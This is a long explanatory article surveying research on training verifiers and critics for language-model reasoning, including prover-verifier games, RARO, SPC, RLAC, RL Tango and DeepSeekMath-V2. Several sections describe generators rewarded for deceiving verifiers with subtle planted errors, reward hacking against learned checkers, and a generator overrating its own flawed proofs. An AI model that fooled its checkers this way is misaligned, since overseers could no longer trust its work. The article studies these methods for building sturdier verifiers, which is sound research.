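The *replay buffer* stores all past answers from the experts and the generator. Half of the critic's training pairs come from the buffer and half from the generator's latest answers. Without the buffer, the critic forgot old tricks as it learned to resist new ones, so the generator could fool it by cycling through the same few. After about 300 steps, the critic's rewards began to fluctuate severely, and learning eventually stopped. Discriminators in image GANs are prone to the same kind of forgetting.

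In the full method, a single model acts as both generator and critic, using different prompts. This saves memory and lets one training batch contain examples of both tasks. The training objective can also weight the two roles differently, and on DeepMath the critic's part had eight times the weight of the generator's. The evidence that sharing a model improves accuracy is weak, since the difference of 1.9 points is no larger than the standard deviation of a single score. The critic is also not a standalone verifier, because it shares all its parameters with the generator.

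RARO also modifies GRPO to ignore responses that exceed a length limit. It no longer divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation or adjusts it for response length, because Cai and colleagues found that these adjustments introduced a bias.

With these measures, rewards were stable on the mathematical tasks, but when RARO trained on poetry, the rewards of both the generator and the critic oscillated. The generator's poems still improved overall. Cai and colleagues don't know how much of the oscillation reflected real differences in poetic taste and how much came from a fault in the training.

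### Results by task

The main methods competing with RARO also learn from expert answers without a checking program. They include fine-tuning on the answers, fine-tuning on answers with added explanations, and rewarding a chain of thought when it makes the expert's answer more probable. The last column shows results for RLVR, which uses a checking program. Poetry scores are the share of poems that GPT-5 preferred to the human original.

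| Task and model size (parameters) | Untrained | Best competitor | RARO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 29.6% | 37.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 3 billion | 39.4% | 43.1% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 44.2% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

RARO beat every competitor except RLVR on every task. It came close to RLVR on Countdown, where checking an answer takes one line of arithmetic. On DeepMath, where checking an answer often means solving the problem, it achieved 55% to 60% of RLVR's improvement at each model size. A learned critic is therefore a usable substitute for a checking program, but training with it can bring considerably less improvement. RARO also takes more training steps than RLVR because the critic has to learn first, and each step on DeepMath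 takes about a third longer.

The poetry result is the only one from a task without a right answer, and it is the hardest to interpret. GPT-5 both wrote the prompts and judged the poems, and Cai and colleagues report no human ratings.

### Using the critic after training

Unlike Liu and colleagues, Cai and colleagues used their critic after training. The generator wrote 16 answers to each problem, and the critic chose one through a knockout tournament, with four votes on each pair and no access to an expert answer. On DeepMath, accuracy rose from 41.6% to 53.6% for the smallest model, from 47.5% to 57.9% for the middle one and from 57.8% to 68.4% for the largest.

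So either the critic had learned something about which answers are correct, or the model could already judge them before training. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model also gained about 10 points under the same tournament settings, going from 39.4% to 49.7%. If it acted as its own judge, which the paper doesn't make clear, RARO's training added little to the critic's ability at that size. The smallest untrained model gained nothing from a tournament, which is better evidence that the training helped. The paper doesn't include another natural comparison, a majority vote among the 16 answers.

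A tournament also tests only part of a verifier's job. The critic has to pick the better of two answers but never has to reject both, even though both will be wrong in most pairs on the hardest problems. All the candidates came from the model that the critic had trained with, so the results don't measure how well it would judge another generator's answers. Cai and colleagues add that the critic may prefer very different answers at different points in training, so anyone who wanted to keep it would have to choose which version to save. They also say they can't extract a stable set of criteria from it.

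### Learning from a teacher's answers

Ye and colleagues, who trained small models to imitate GPT-5-Chat in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, also have their discriminator compare answers in pairs. In their method, *generative adversarial distillation*, training the discriminator reduces the quantity

−log σ(*D*(teacher's answer) − *D*(student's answer))

*D* now outputs a score that can be any number, and σ converts the difference between two scores into a probability. If the teacher's answer scores 2 and the student's scores 1, the discriminator assigns a 73% probability that the first answer is the teacher's, and the quantity is about 0.31. The quantity gets smaller as the teacher's score rises further above the student's.

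Comparing answers worked better than classifying them separately, as it did in RARO. With a 3-billion-parameter student, it raised the final score on held-out chat prompts from 47.9 to 48.9. But the comparison uses only the differences between the discriminator's scores, so adding 10 to all of them would not change the result. The discriminator can therefore rank answers to a prompt, but it has no fixed score above which an answer is good enough to accept.

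Ye and colleagues' analysis suggests that their discriminator mostly learned about style. A student that was only fine-tuned on the teacher's answers repeated more of the teacher's exact phrases than the adversarially trained student but scored lower. They conclude that adversarial training captured the teacher's overall style better, which is what they wanted from the student. They keep only the student, and none of their main tests measures whether the discriminator can recognize a wrong answer.

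A follow-up, *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), shows that the discriminator's reward depends on which of the student's answers it trains against. Two discriminators trained with the same teacher but different students could therefore judge the same answer differently. The follow-up makes the reward more stable by keeping some comparisons in training for longer, much as RARO does with its replay buffer. A standalone verifier would also need to give the same verdict on a solution regardless of which generator it had trained with.

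### Changing what the labels mean

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, address the problem of style directly. They argue that if every expert solution counts as good and every generated one as bad, the critic learns to recognize style instead of the quality of reasoning. So they sort the solutions differently:

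- The good examples are expert solutions and generated solutions that reach the expert's answer.
- The bad examples are generated solutions that reach a different answer and expert solutions into which the researchers have inserted errors.

Both groups now contain expert and generated writing, so authorship predicts the label much less reliably. A generated copy of Solution A counts as good and Solution B as bad. Solution C still counts as good because its answer is 80. The damaged expert solutions partly make up for this by training the critic to reject a false step even when the writing looks expert.

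Their critic reads the reasoning itself and can score every token. They tested it as a checker as well as a source of rewards. Using it to choose among 16 solutions raised accuracy by up to 17.4 percentage points, and it located the faulty step with up to 86.1% accuracy. Both figures are the best results across several models and datasets, which cover grade-school mathematics, medicine and a broad range of other subjects. The learned reward also transferred to other tasks and models in most of their tests.

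Scoring every token helps find errors but can harm training, so the best critic for training a generator may not be the best one for checking its solutions. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, the generator reached 85.8% when the critic scored only the end of each solution, 78.8% when it scored every fifteenth token, and 38.4% when it scored every token. Fine-tuning on the expert solutions gave 70.1%.

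The system by Fanconi and colleagues offers the most direct evidence of the group that a model can learn to check reasoning from expert examples. But except for the damaged solutions, its labels depend on whether the final answer matches the expert's, not on who wrote the solution. Its critic is therefore more like the verifier that Cobbe and colleagues trained with an answer key in 2021 than like the discriminator in a GAN.

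## What happens when one model is rewarded for the other's mistakes?

Fanconi and colleagues trained their critic partly on expert solutions into which they had deliberately inserted errors. Other researchers train a model to insert the errors and reward that model when the verifier misses them. They use a check, such as an answer key, to determine whether each solution is correct, and they reward the verifier when its judgment matches the result.

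### The prover-verifier game

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, worked out the theory on small neural networks. The verifier must answer a yes-or-no question that it can't easily settle alone, and a more powerful network, the prover, sends it a message. The verifier is rewarded for answering correctly, while the prover is rewarded for getting the verifier to answer "yes", whether or not that is right. The two therefore cooperate when the true answer is "yes" and compete when it is "no".

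The prover's penalty is −log of the probability that the verifier gives to "yes", and the verifier's penalty is −log of the probability it gives to the correct answer. If the verifier gives "yes" a probability of 90%, the prover's penalty is about 0.1 whichever answer is correct. The verifier's penalty is about 0.1 if the correct answer is "yes" and about 2.3 if it is "no".

Ideally, some prover can get the verifier to accept every true claim, and no prover can get it to accept a false one. Whether the game reaches this outcome depends on which player commits first. A player commits by fixing its strategy for all questions, here its weights, and the other player then responds as well as it can.

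If the prover commits first, it does best by sending messages that carry no information, because the verifier learns to use any information in them, including information that exposes false claims. Suppose half the claims are true. With uninformative messages, the verifier can only answer "yes" with 50% probability, and the prover's penalty is 0.69. If the messages let the verifier answer "yes" with 90% probability on true claims and 10% on false ones, the prover's penalty is 0.11 on true claims and 2.30 on false ones, an average of about 1.2.

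If the verifier commits first, before either player receives the question, it needs a rule that holds up against the prover's best response. Anil and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of this version is free of soundness and completeness errors, provided the verifier is capable of such a rule. The timing of the question matters because a verifier that already has the question could commit to the right answer and ignore the prover. If both players commit at the same time, there is an equilibrium in which the verifier uses a reliable rule, but there is also one in which it ignores every message.

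Training usually updates the two networks in turn, so neither fixes its strategy before the other. Anil and colleagues therefore test the verifier by freezing it and training the prover further. High accuracy during joint training isn't enough to show that the verifier is reliable, because it may have learned to spot some quirk of the prover's messages that happens to accompany false claims.

In one experiment, the verifier had to report the colour of a small plus sign in a 10-by-10 image but could look at only part of the image, and the prover advised it where to look. A verifier trained against a self-interested prover withstood adversarial advice almost perfectly. One trained with a prover that always helped accepted every false claim once the prover became adversarial.

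### Helpful and deceptive generators

In July 2024, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried the game on language models in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They mainly wanted legible solutions, meaning ones that people could check easily, and used a small verifier as a substitute for a person with little time. Both models came from the GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment the verifier had about a thousandth of the generator's pretraining compute.

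The problems came from GSM8K and a set of 100,000 similar problems written by ChatGPT. The generator was prompted to be either helpful or deceptive. It wrote a batch of solutions for each problem and role, and each solution's verifier score was measured relative to the batch average.

| Final answer | Verifier's score | Reward if helpful | Reward if deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.8 above average | +0.8 | −0.8 |
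| Wrong | 0.8 above average | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| Either | At or below average | −1 | −1 |

The helpful generator gets the highest reward for convincing solutions with right answers, and the deceptive generator for convincing solutions with wrong ones. Because the referee checks only the final answer, the verifier still learns to accept solutions like C, and the deceptive generator has no incentive to write them.

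Each round of training had the following steps:

1. Train a new verifier on solutions from the original generator and from earlier rounds, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers.
2. Freeze the verifier and train a new generator in both roles.
3. Add the generator's solutions to the verifier's training data for the next round.

Both models started each round from their original weights, and only the collection of solutions changed between rounds. The verifier therefore committed first in every round, as the theory recommends, and learned from the solutions that had fooled earlier verifiers.

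OpenAI's research summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), shows how the deceptive solutions changed. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. In round 1, the deceptive generator correctly found that Shawna is 9 but gave 5 × 9 as 36. In round 3, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. Every multiplication in the round 3 solution is correct, so a checker has to compare the solution with the problem to find the mistake.

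### What the OpenAI experiment achieved

To test the verifiers, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate generators solely to deceive them. These generators took longer to fool verifiers from later rounds. After the first round, none fooled a verifier with a hundredth of the generator's compute within 8,000 training steps. Verifiers with a thousandth of the compute remained vulnerable to two of the three types of attack until the fifth and last round. The researchers acknowledge that these attacks were far from exhaustive.

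A larger verifier wasn't always better. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the generator's compute was too weak and made training unstable, but one with as much compute as the generator didn't become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a generator can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier very similar to itself, although they can't rule out that poorly chosen training settings were the cause.

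The human results are about the generator. In the main study, 75 people judged solutions 15,983 times, with 45 seconds for each judgement. Solutions from generators trained only for correct answers had become hard to check. The generators solved each problem in several ways, and late in training much of their writing was unintelligible. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones. The helpful generator's solutions became easier to check over the rounds, and by the end people judged them as accurately as the original generator's.

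This legibility limited the helpful generator's accuracy, which improved only half as much as that of a generator trained for correct answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a second model could avoid some of this loss by rewriting the first model's reasoning for a human reader, but they didn't try it.

They also report that people found the deceptive generator's solutions harder to judge in later rounds. This evidence is weaker because it comes from a pilot study in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

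The helpful generator writes mostly correct solutions and the deceptive generator mostly wrong ones, so a verifier can do well by recognising which role produced a solution. It can therefore end up as a discriminator even when it is trained on correctness labels. To measure this risk, the researchers trained a very small model to guess the role. By the end of the first round it could tell the roles apart almost perfectly, but in the last round it did little better than chance.

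The reward in the table probably helped. An unconvincing solution earns −1 in either role, which pushes both roles toward whatever the verifier finds convincing. With a different reward that prioritized having the right or wrong answer over being convincing, the roles remained easy to tell apart, and deceiving the verifier didn't become steadily harder.

### Planting errors in single steps

An answer key can be used to decide a contest over whole solutions, but it can't label individual steps. *SPC* (Self-Play Critic; Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) runs the contest one step at a time, starting with two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. One copy, the deceptive generator, takes a correct step from another model's solution, chooses one of five common types of error and rewrites the step to contain it. The other, the critic, is a generative verifier that reads the solution up to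 and including the rewritten step and judges that step. If the critic misses the error, the generator gets +1 and the critic gets −1. If the critic finds it, the rewards are reversed.

The rewritten step might still be correct, so the method checks it by having the model that wrote the original solution sample endings from both the original and rewritten steps. The rewritten step counts as an error only if at least 75% of the endings from the original step reach the right answer and none of those from the rewritten step do.

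Changing step 2 of Solution A to "100 ÷ 5 = 25" would probably pass this test, since most endings would then give Jeff 100 dollars. Errors that cancel out or that the model repairs would fail. The planted errors are therefore nearly certain to be harmful, but the critic is not trained on any that leave the final answer intact.

The generator is also penalized when its altered step fails the test. Without this penalty, training reduced its success rate at planting real errors from 21.5% to 12.1%.

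Chen and colleagues tested the critic on three collections of human-labelled steps, with equal numbers of correct and wrong steps. The wrong steps were natural errors, made by models trying to solve the problem. Each score is the average of the share of correct steps accepted and the share of wrong steps rejected, so guessing would score 50%.

| Test | Before the game | After one round | After two rounds |
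|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | 70.8% | 76.8% | 77.7% |
| PRM800K | 71.0% | 72.8% | 75.8% |
| DeltaBench | 54.9% | 58.8% | 60.5% |

Both models first learned from PRM800K, a set of human labels that Lightman and colleagues collected. The game then improved the critic without new human labels, so the abstract's claim that the method eliminates manual step annotation is true only of the game itself.

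On DeltaBench, which includes long reasoning from models such as DeepSeek-R1, the critic also got worse in a way that the average doesn't show. It made far fewer completeness errors, accepting 68.2% of correct steps, up from 45.9%. But it made more soundness errors, catching 52.8% of wrong steps, down from 64.0%. The share of accepted steps that were correct rose only from 56% to 59%.

A second round of training didn't always help. The deceptive generator beat the newest critic only 13.2% of the time, and when Chen and colleagues trained the critic on those contests, its ProcessBench score fell to 72.0%. The score reached 77.7% when they matched the generator against an older, weaker critic instead.

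The trained critic also worked with models other than the one it was trained against. It checked each step of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's solutions, and the Qwen model rewrote any steps the critic rejected. This raised accuracy on 500 problems from MATH from 78.0% to 83.0%. A majority vote among five solutions, without the critic, reached 82.0%, and combining the two methods reached 85.2%.

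### Another referee and another set of payoffs

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, play a similar game with two 8-billion-parameter Llama models. The verifier gets +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The generator's reward is as follows:

- +1 if it writes a wrong step and the verifier accepts it
- 0 if it writes a wrong step and the verifier rejects it
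- −1 if the step is still correct

Even a generator that can't fool the verifier does better by planting an obvious error than by leaving the step correct. In one example about rolling a die, the generator first miscounted the odd faces, later misread the rules, and eventually took a simple average of probabilities where the problem called for a weighted one.

The referee is a program that compares the altered step with a reference solution by text similarity, names and numbers, and the order of operations. This takes much less compute than completing the solution many times. The program can presumably also catch errors that would later cancel out, but it might label a valid alternative method, such as false position, as an error.

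The verifier could also score well by recognising textbook style rather than errors. Half of its training examples are steps from reference solutions and the other half are errors written by the generator, so a step's source almost always indicates whether it is correct. The verifier's results on other models' solutions suggest that it learned more than style.

The adversarially trained verifier guided the open model GPT-OSS-20B to 73.0% on JEEBench, a set of questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, compared with 68.3% for the strongest competing verifier. On problems from MATH, which supplied the training data, the two verifiers tied at 91.0%. Training the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model with rewards from the adversarially trained verifier raised its accuracy on MATH from 76.8% to 86.8%, while rewards for final answers alone raised it to 80.0%.

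The headline gain of 3.4 points over the strongest competing verifier is less reliable because some of the paper's averages don't match the scores beside them. A simple average of those scores over the five tests and four models gives a gain of about 2.3 points.

Juneja and colleagues also varied the sizes of the generator and the verifier. Making the generator larger helped more than making the verifier larger, which they attribute to the larger generator's wider range of errors. A developer with a fixed budget might therefore benefit from spending part of it on a larger generator, although this comparison involved only models with 8 and 13 billion parameters.

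### Rewarding the critic for finding faults

*RLAC* (2025), short for Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic, reverses the roles. The generator tries to do the task well, and the critic is rewarded when the generator makes mistakes. The method is meant for tasks with too many requirements to check, such as a biography in which every fact should be true or a program that should handle every possible input.

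The critic reads the generator's output and names one likely fault, such as a doubtful date in a biography or an input on which a program may fail. An outside validator then checks only that point, by comparing the fact with Wikipedia or running the program on that input. If the fault is real, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0. Otherwise, the rewards are reversed.

Let *R*(*a*, *c*) be 1 if output *a* meets requirement *c* and 0 if it doesn't. An output is fully correct only if it meets every requirement, which is the same as saying that

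the smallest value of *R*(*a*, *c*) over all requirements *c* is 1.

An output is wrong if it fails even one requirement, so a perfect critic, which always picks a failed requirement when there is one, would need only one check. If 3 of the 25 facts in a biography are false, checking one at random finds an error 12% of the time, while checking the one a perfect critic picks finds an error every time.

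In eight-sentence biographies written by an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, this training raised the share of facts that were true from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% but needed 5.7 times as many checks. The gains on code were smaller. A 7-billion-parameter model's average score on several programming tests rose from 55.1% to 56.6%, compared with 55.9% for a method that ran about 40 times as many test cases.

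A further experiment, with a 4-billion-parameter model, shows what the validator and the critic's training each contribute.

| Training | True facts per biography | False facts per biography | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Validator gives random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |
| Critic stays fixed | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Critic keeps learning | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

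Training the two models against each other achieved nothing without a reliable way to judge which one was right. Training against a fixed critic produced the highest share of true facts, partly because the generator learned to state fewer facts. With a critic that kept learning, the generator stated more true facts than before training. On code, the share of the fixed critic's tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds, while the learning critic's share stayed above 39%.

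*RLAC*'s critic always names a fault, even in a perfect output, so it isn't a complete verifier, and the validator has to decide whether to accept the output. The validator can do this when the fault concerns a date or a test case. But if the critic questioned a step in an informal proof, the validator would have to judge that step, which is the problem a verifier is supposed to solve.

### Do planted errors resemble natural ones?

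In *RLAC*, none of the generator's errors are planted, whereas the other methods plant at least some errors. A verifier that learns to find only planted errors isn't much use, because the mistakes models make when answering normally may be different.

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) report the clearest negative result in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They inserted artificial errors into chains of reasoning and trained models to recognise and correct them. Performance barely improved, even on simple tasks. The models were much worse at correcting their own errors than the artificial ones, although the artificial errors covered most of the kinds the models made. Even when a model detected its own mistake, it often made the same mistake again.

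This doesn't settle the question for verifiers. Wu and colleagues tested whether a model could repair its own work, but a verifier only has to reject a wrong step. They also used ordinary supervised training on errors that didn't adapt to the model, while the generator a verifier trains against keeps changing. Self-correction may also respond better to reinforcement learning. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) still corrupts correct reasoning, but it rewards the model for reaching the right answer instead of showing it a correction to copy.

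A trained adversary can also write more natural errors than a fixed procedure can. *Seirênes* (2026) trains an adversary to give misleading hints to a model solving mathematics problems. The hints are usually half-true continuations of the argument. Those from a 4-billion-parameter adversary also lowered the scores of leading Gemini and GPT models, so its errors evidently worked on more than the model it was trained against.

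The best evidence on verifiers comes from tests with natural errors, and most of it is favourable. Chen and colleagues' critic improved on all three of its tests, if we count correct and wrong steps equally. Juneja and colleagues' verifier agreed with human step labels better than its competitors did. One competitor had learned from steps that models wrote while trying to solve problems, so this is close to a comparison between training on planted errors and training on natural ones. But the two verifiers also got their labels in different ways, so the type of error may not explain the difference.

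Adversarial training can prepare a verifier for the errors its opponent can produce, so a weak or narrow opponent will leave gaps. Juneja and colleagues found that their verifier often missed theorems applied where they don't hold. It accepted a solution that used a test for alternating series on a series that didn't alternate, and another that used Jensen's inequality on a function without the required shape. They suspect their generator was bad at inserting this type of error. The critic from Chen and colleagues had trained only on short solutions, and it became worse at catching wrong steps in long reasoning.

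As a precaution, Kirchner and colleagues kept the original generator's natural errors in the verifier's training data. But a verifier that trains a generator also has to withstand a third type of error, which comes from reward hacking. To study this, they removed the roles and rewarded the generator only for the verifier's score. They continued each round until fewer than 20% of the generator's answers were right, then trained the next verifier on solutions from the whole round. The generator generally took longer to go wrong in later rounds. However, these verifiers became better at resisting deliberately deceptive generators only in some cases, so practice against one type of error doesn't reliably protect against another.

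## What if both models are trained on correctness?

The main alternative to a contest, in which one model gains when the other fails, is to train the two models together and reward the generator for correct solutions and the verifier for correct verdicts. The verifier learns from the mistakes the generator makes while trying to solve problems, so nobody has to insert errors deliberately.

### Two models that learn in turns

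*RL Tango* (Zha et al., 2025) trained two Qwen models with 7 billion parameters each. The generator started from a version specialised in mathematics, and the verifier from the general version, which can read longer texts but is worse at mathematics, so the verifier was the weaker model at first.

After the verifier had practised alone for 40 steps, training alternated between three updates of the generator and one of the verifier, because the generator learned more slowly. The verifier is generative. It writes an analysis of every step, marks the step correct or incorrect, and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. The rewards are as follows:

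- The generator earns 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the solution has *K* steps, it also earns 1/*K* for each step that the verifier marks correct and −1/*K* for each step that the verifier marks incorrect.
- The verifier earns 1 if its verdict agrees with the answer key and 0 if not, plus up to 0.8 for following the required format.

Suppose the generator writes Solution B, and the verifier marks its three steps correct, incorrect and incorrect. The step rewards are +1/3, −1/3 and −1/3. Training credits each step with its own reward plus those of all later steps. Before any comparison with the rest of the group, the totals are −1/3 for step 1, −2/3 for step 2 and −1/3 for step 3. Step 2, which contains the error, gets the largest penalty, whereas a reward based only on the answer key would penalize all three steps equally.

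The verifier never receives step labels, so it can learn to mark steps well only because careful marking helps it reach the right verdict. It also has the usual weakness of verifiers trained on final answers, since it loses reward if it rejects Solution C.

The step marks make up only a small part of the generator's training signal, so the generator has little to gain from fooling the verifier. Zha and colleagues reduce the marks' weight from 10% to 0.1% to limit reward hacking late in training.

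Without a further adjustment, the verifier soon collapsed into always answering "incorrect", because the generator got most problems wrong early in training and that verdict was usually right. GRPO can't easily correct this, since a group of identical verdicts provides no training signal.

The fix was to give more weight to whichever kind of solution, right or wrong, was rarer. Each solution's weight is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of solutions of its kind. With 90 wrong solutions and 10 right ones, each right solution counts three times as much as each wrong one, which raises the right solutions' share of the total weight from 10% to 25%.

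### What joint training added

The table shows the generator's accuracy with one attempt per problem.

| Test | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO on final answers | GRPO with the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 66.6% | 74.6% | 81.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 28.1% | 36.9% | 43.9% |
| AMC 2023 | 27.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3% | 13.3% | 20.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 20.0% |
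| Average | 25.8% | 37.0% | 46.1% |

Zha and colleagues emphasise that accuracy doubled on AIME 2025, but this was an increase from only three problems to six out of 30. The result on MATH-500 is more convincing because 34 more problems were solved. The average also rose by more than nine points with each of two other reinforcement learning algorithms.

The generator matched the final accuracy of ordinary GRPO after 60 updates instead of 200. This count excludes the verifier's updates and the analysis it writes for every solution, so the saving in computation must be smaller than the saving in updates.

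The verifier was tested on ProcessBench, where it has to find the first faulty step in a solution or report that there is none. The score is the harmonic mean of its accuracies on faulty and correct solutions, so a verifier that rejects everything scores 0. The last two columns cover the hardest parts of the test.

| Model | Average | OlympiadBench part | Omni-MATH part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jointly trained verifier, 7 billion parameters | 43.9 | 37.8 | 36.3 |
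| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 32.6 | 29.7 | 27.4 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B, a trained step verifier | 42.1 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | 45.5 | 32.5 | 31.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 49.3 | 40.0 | 38.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 52.7 | 46.7 | 41.0 |

The small, jointly trained verifier beat the 72-billion-parameter mathematics model on the two hardest parts. Joint training clearly helped it, but two much larger general models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, scored higher on average and on both of those parts with only a prompt.

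Zha and colleagues froze each model in turn to see whether the two needed each other. They used 1.5-billion-parameter models and a much simpler task. The generator had to join the last letters of a list of words, so "apple, tree, dog" gives "eeg", and a program could label every step.

With a frozen generator, the verifier improved at first and then levelled off. With a frozen verifier, the generator made no progress for 20 updates and ended up worse than a generator trained without a verifier. The frozen verifier had learned little more than the output format, so this result shows that a bad verifier can be worse than none, but not that a verifier has to keep learning. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their discriminator on a stronger model's judgments before freezing it, and it did improve their generator.

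### Right verdicts for invented reasons

One of the sample solutions from *RL Tango* counts the integers *n* for which the square root of (log(*n*²) − (log *n*)²) / (log *n* − 3) is a real number. The generator's answer is 1000, but the correct answer is 901. The generator's first real mistake is to treat a positive number divided by a negative one as positive. The verifier instead flags the step before it, a harmless division into intervals, because it mistakes ranges of log *n* for ranges of *n*. A verifier that rejects this solution still gets its full reward if it identifies the wrong error, because the reward depends on the verdict.

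Invented faults are a bigger problem for proofs, which often have no final answer to check. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, tried to prevent them. They collected 17,503 proof problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics, and had a DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample of the proofs:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
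- 0.5 for a proof that is sound overall but has minor errors or leaves out details
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a serious gap

The verifier reads a proof, writes an analysis of any faults and predicts the expert's score. Its reward, if it follows the required format, is

*R*<sub>score</sub> = 1 − |predicted score − expert's score|

If the verifier gives 1 to a proof that the expert scored 0.5, it gets a reward of 0.5. If both score a proof 0, the verifier gets a reward of 1, even if the fault it describes doesn't exist.

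Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier, which judges not only whether the reported faults are real but also whether they justify the score. Its training data came from experts who had scored the verifier's analyses in the same way. The verifier's reward then became

*R*<sub>verifier</sub> = *R*<sub>score</sub> × *R*<sub>meta</sub>

*R*<sub>meta</sub> is the meta-verifier's score for the analysis. The two are multiplied, so a correct score with an imaginary fault can now earn 0.

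With this reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on held-out proofs, while its predicted scores stayed as accurate as before. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the meta-verifier measured the quality, and the verifier had been trained to raise the meta-verifier's score. Expert ratings of the new analyses would be better evidence, especially since Wu and Raghunathan's stand-in meta-verifier had little effect.

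### A generator that assesses its own proofs

The generator learns to write proofs that the verifier scores highly. There is no answer key, so it can gain whenever the verifier accepts a false proof (a soundness error), just as a GAN's generator gains from fooling the discriminator. But its role is not to deceive, so it is not rewarded for choosing a false proof over a correct one.

Shao and colleagues noticed that a generator asked to write a proof and assess it tended to call the proof correct, even when the verifier could easily find flaws. They decided to reward accurate self-assessment. After each proof, the generator writes an analysis like the verifier's and gives itself a score. If the format is right, its reward is

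*R*<sub>generator</sub> = 0.76 × *s* + 0.24 × (1 − |*s*′ − *s*|) × *R*<sub>meta</sub>

*s* is the verifier's score for the proof, *s*′ is the generator's own score, and *R*<sub>meta</sub> now measures the quality of the self-assessment. The table shows the reward when *R*<sub>meta</sub> is 1.

| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
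| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

When a proof has failed, the generator receives a reward of 0.24 if it reports the failure and nothing if it reports that the proof works. The reward is highest if it finds and repairs the fault, which encourages it to check its proof before finishing.

The two models are also closely related, because in each iteration DeepSeek trained the verifier first, then used it as the starting point for the generator. From the second iteration on, the verifier started from a model that combined both skills. DeepSeek made this model by *rejection fine-tuning*, which means generating many outputs, discarding the poor ones and training on the rest. The final generator does both jobs, so this procedure doesn't leave a standalone verifier. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) argues for training one model to do both.

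### Labelling new proofs automatically

As the generator improves, its errors get subtler and experts take longer to find them. Shao and colleagues eventually replaced the experts with a procedure that runs the verifier and meta-verifier many times.

Suppose the generator has to prove that *n*⁵ − *n* is divisible by 30 for every whole number *n*. It factors the expression into (*n* − 1) × *n* × (*n* + 1) × (*n*² + 1). The first three factors are consecutive numbers, so their product is divisible by 6. It then writes that *n*² + 1 is a multiple of 5 whenever *n* isn't, and concludes that the whole expression is divisible by 30. The theorem is true, but the step about *n*² + 1 is false. When *n* is 4, *n*² + 1 is 17, and the factor of 5 comes from *n* + 1.

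The paper gives the numbers of checks as variables, so this example uses made-up values: eight analyses, five meta-verifications of each reported fault, and a minimum of two confirmed analyses.

1. The verifier analyses the proof eight times. Five analyses find no fault and give a score of 1. The other three give 0. Two of these point out that the claim fails for *n* = 4, and one wrongly objects that three consecutive numbers might not include a multiple of 3.
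2. The meta-verifier checks each of the three critical analyses five times. Most of its checks confirm the two that cite *n* = 4, and most reject the other one.
3. The lowest score is 0, and two confirmed analyses support it, so the proof gets the label 0.

A majority vote would have accepted this proof by five to three. If the meta-verifier had confirmed only one of the analyses, the procedure would have discarded the proof or sent it to an expert. If the meta-verifier had confirmed none, the proof would have received the label 1.

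This works because checking a reported fault is easier than finding one, and because a single real fault is enough to reject a proof. Suppose each analysis has a 20% chance of finding the fault and the meta-verifier is always right. About half the time, at least two of eight analyses will find the fault, and the proof will get the correct label. About a third of the time, only one will find it. About one time in six, all eight will miss it, and the faulty proof will get the label 1.

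More analyses reduce this risk, but only for faults that the verifier sometimes detects. If it never detects a fault, the label is always 1, and the next verifier trains on that mistake. Shao and colleagues used only automatic labels in the last two iterations and report that these agreed well with expert judgments.

### Competition results and their cost

DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems, for 83.3% of the points. On the 2024 Putnam competition, an undergraduate contest in North America, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Unnamed mathematical experts, rather than the competitions' own graders, scored the proofs, and both sets of problems had been public for months.

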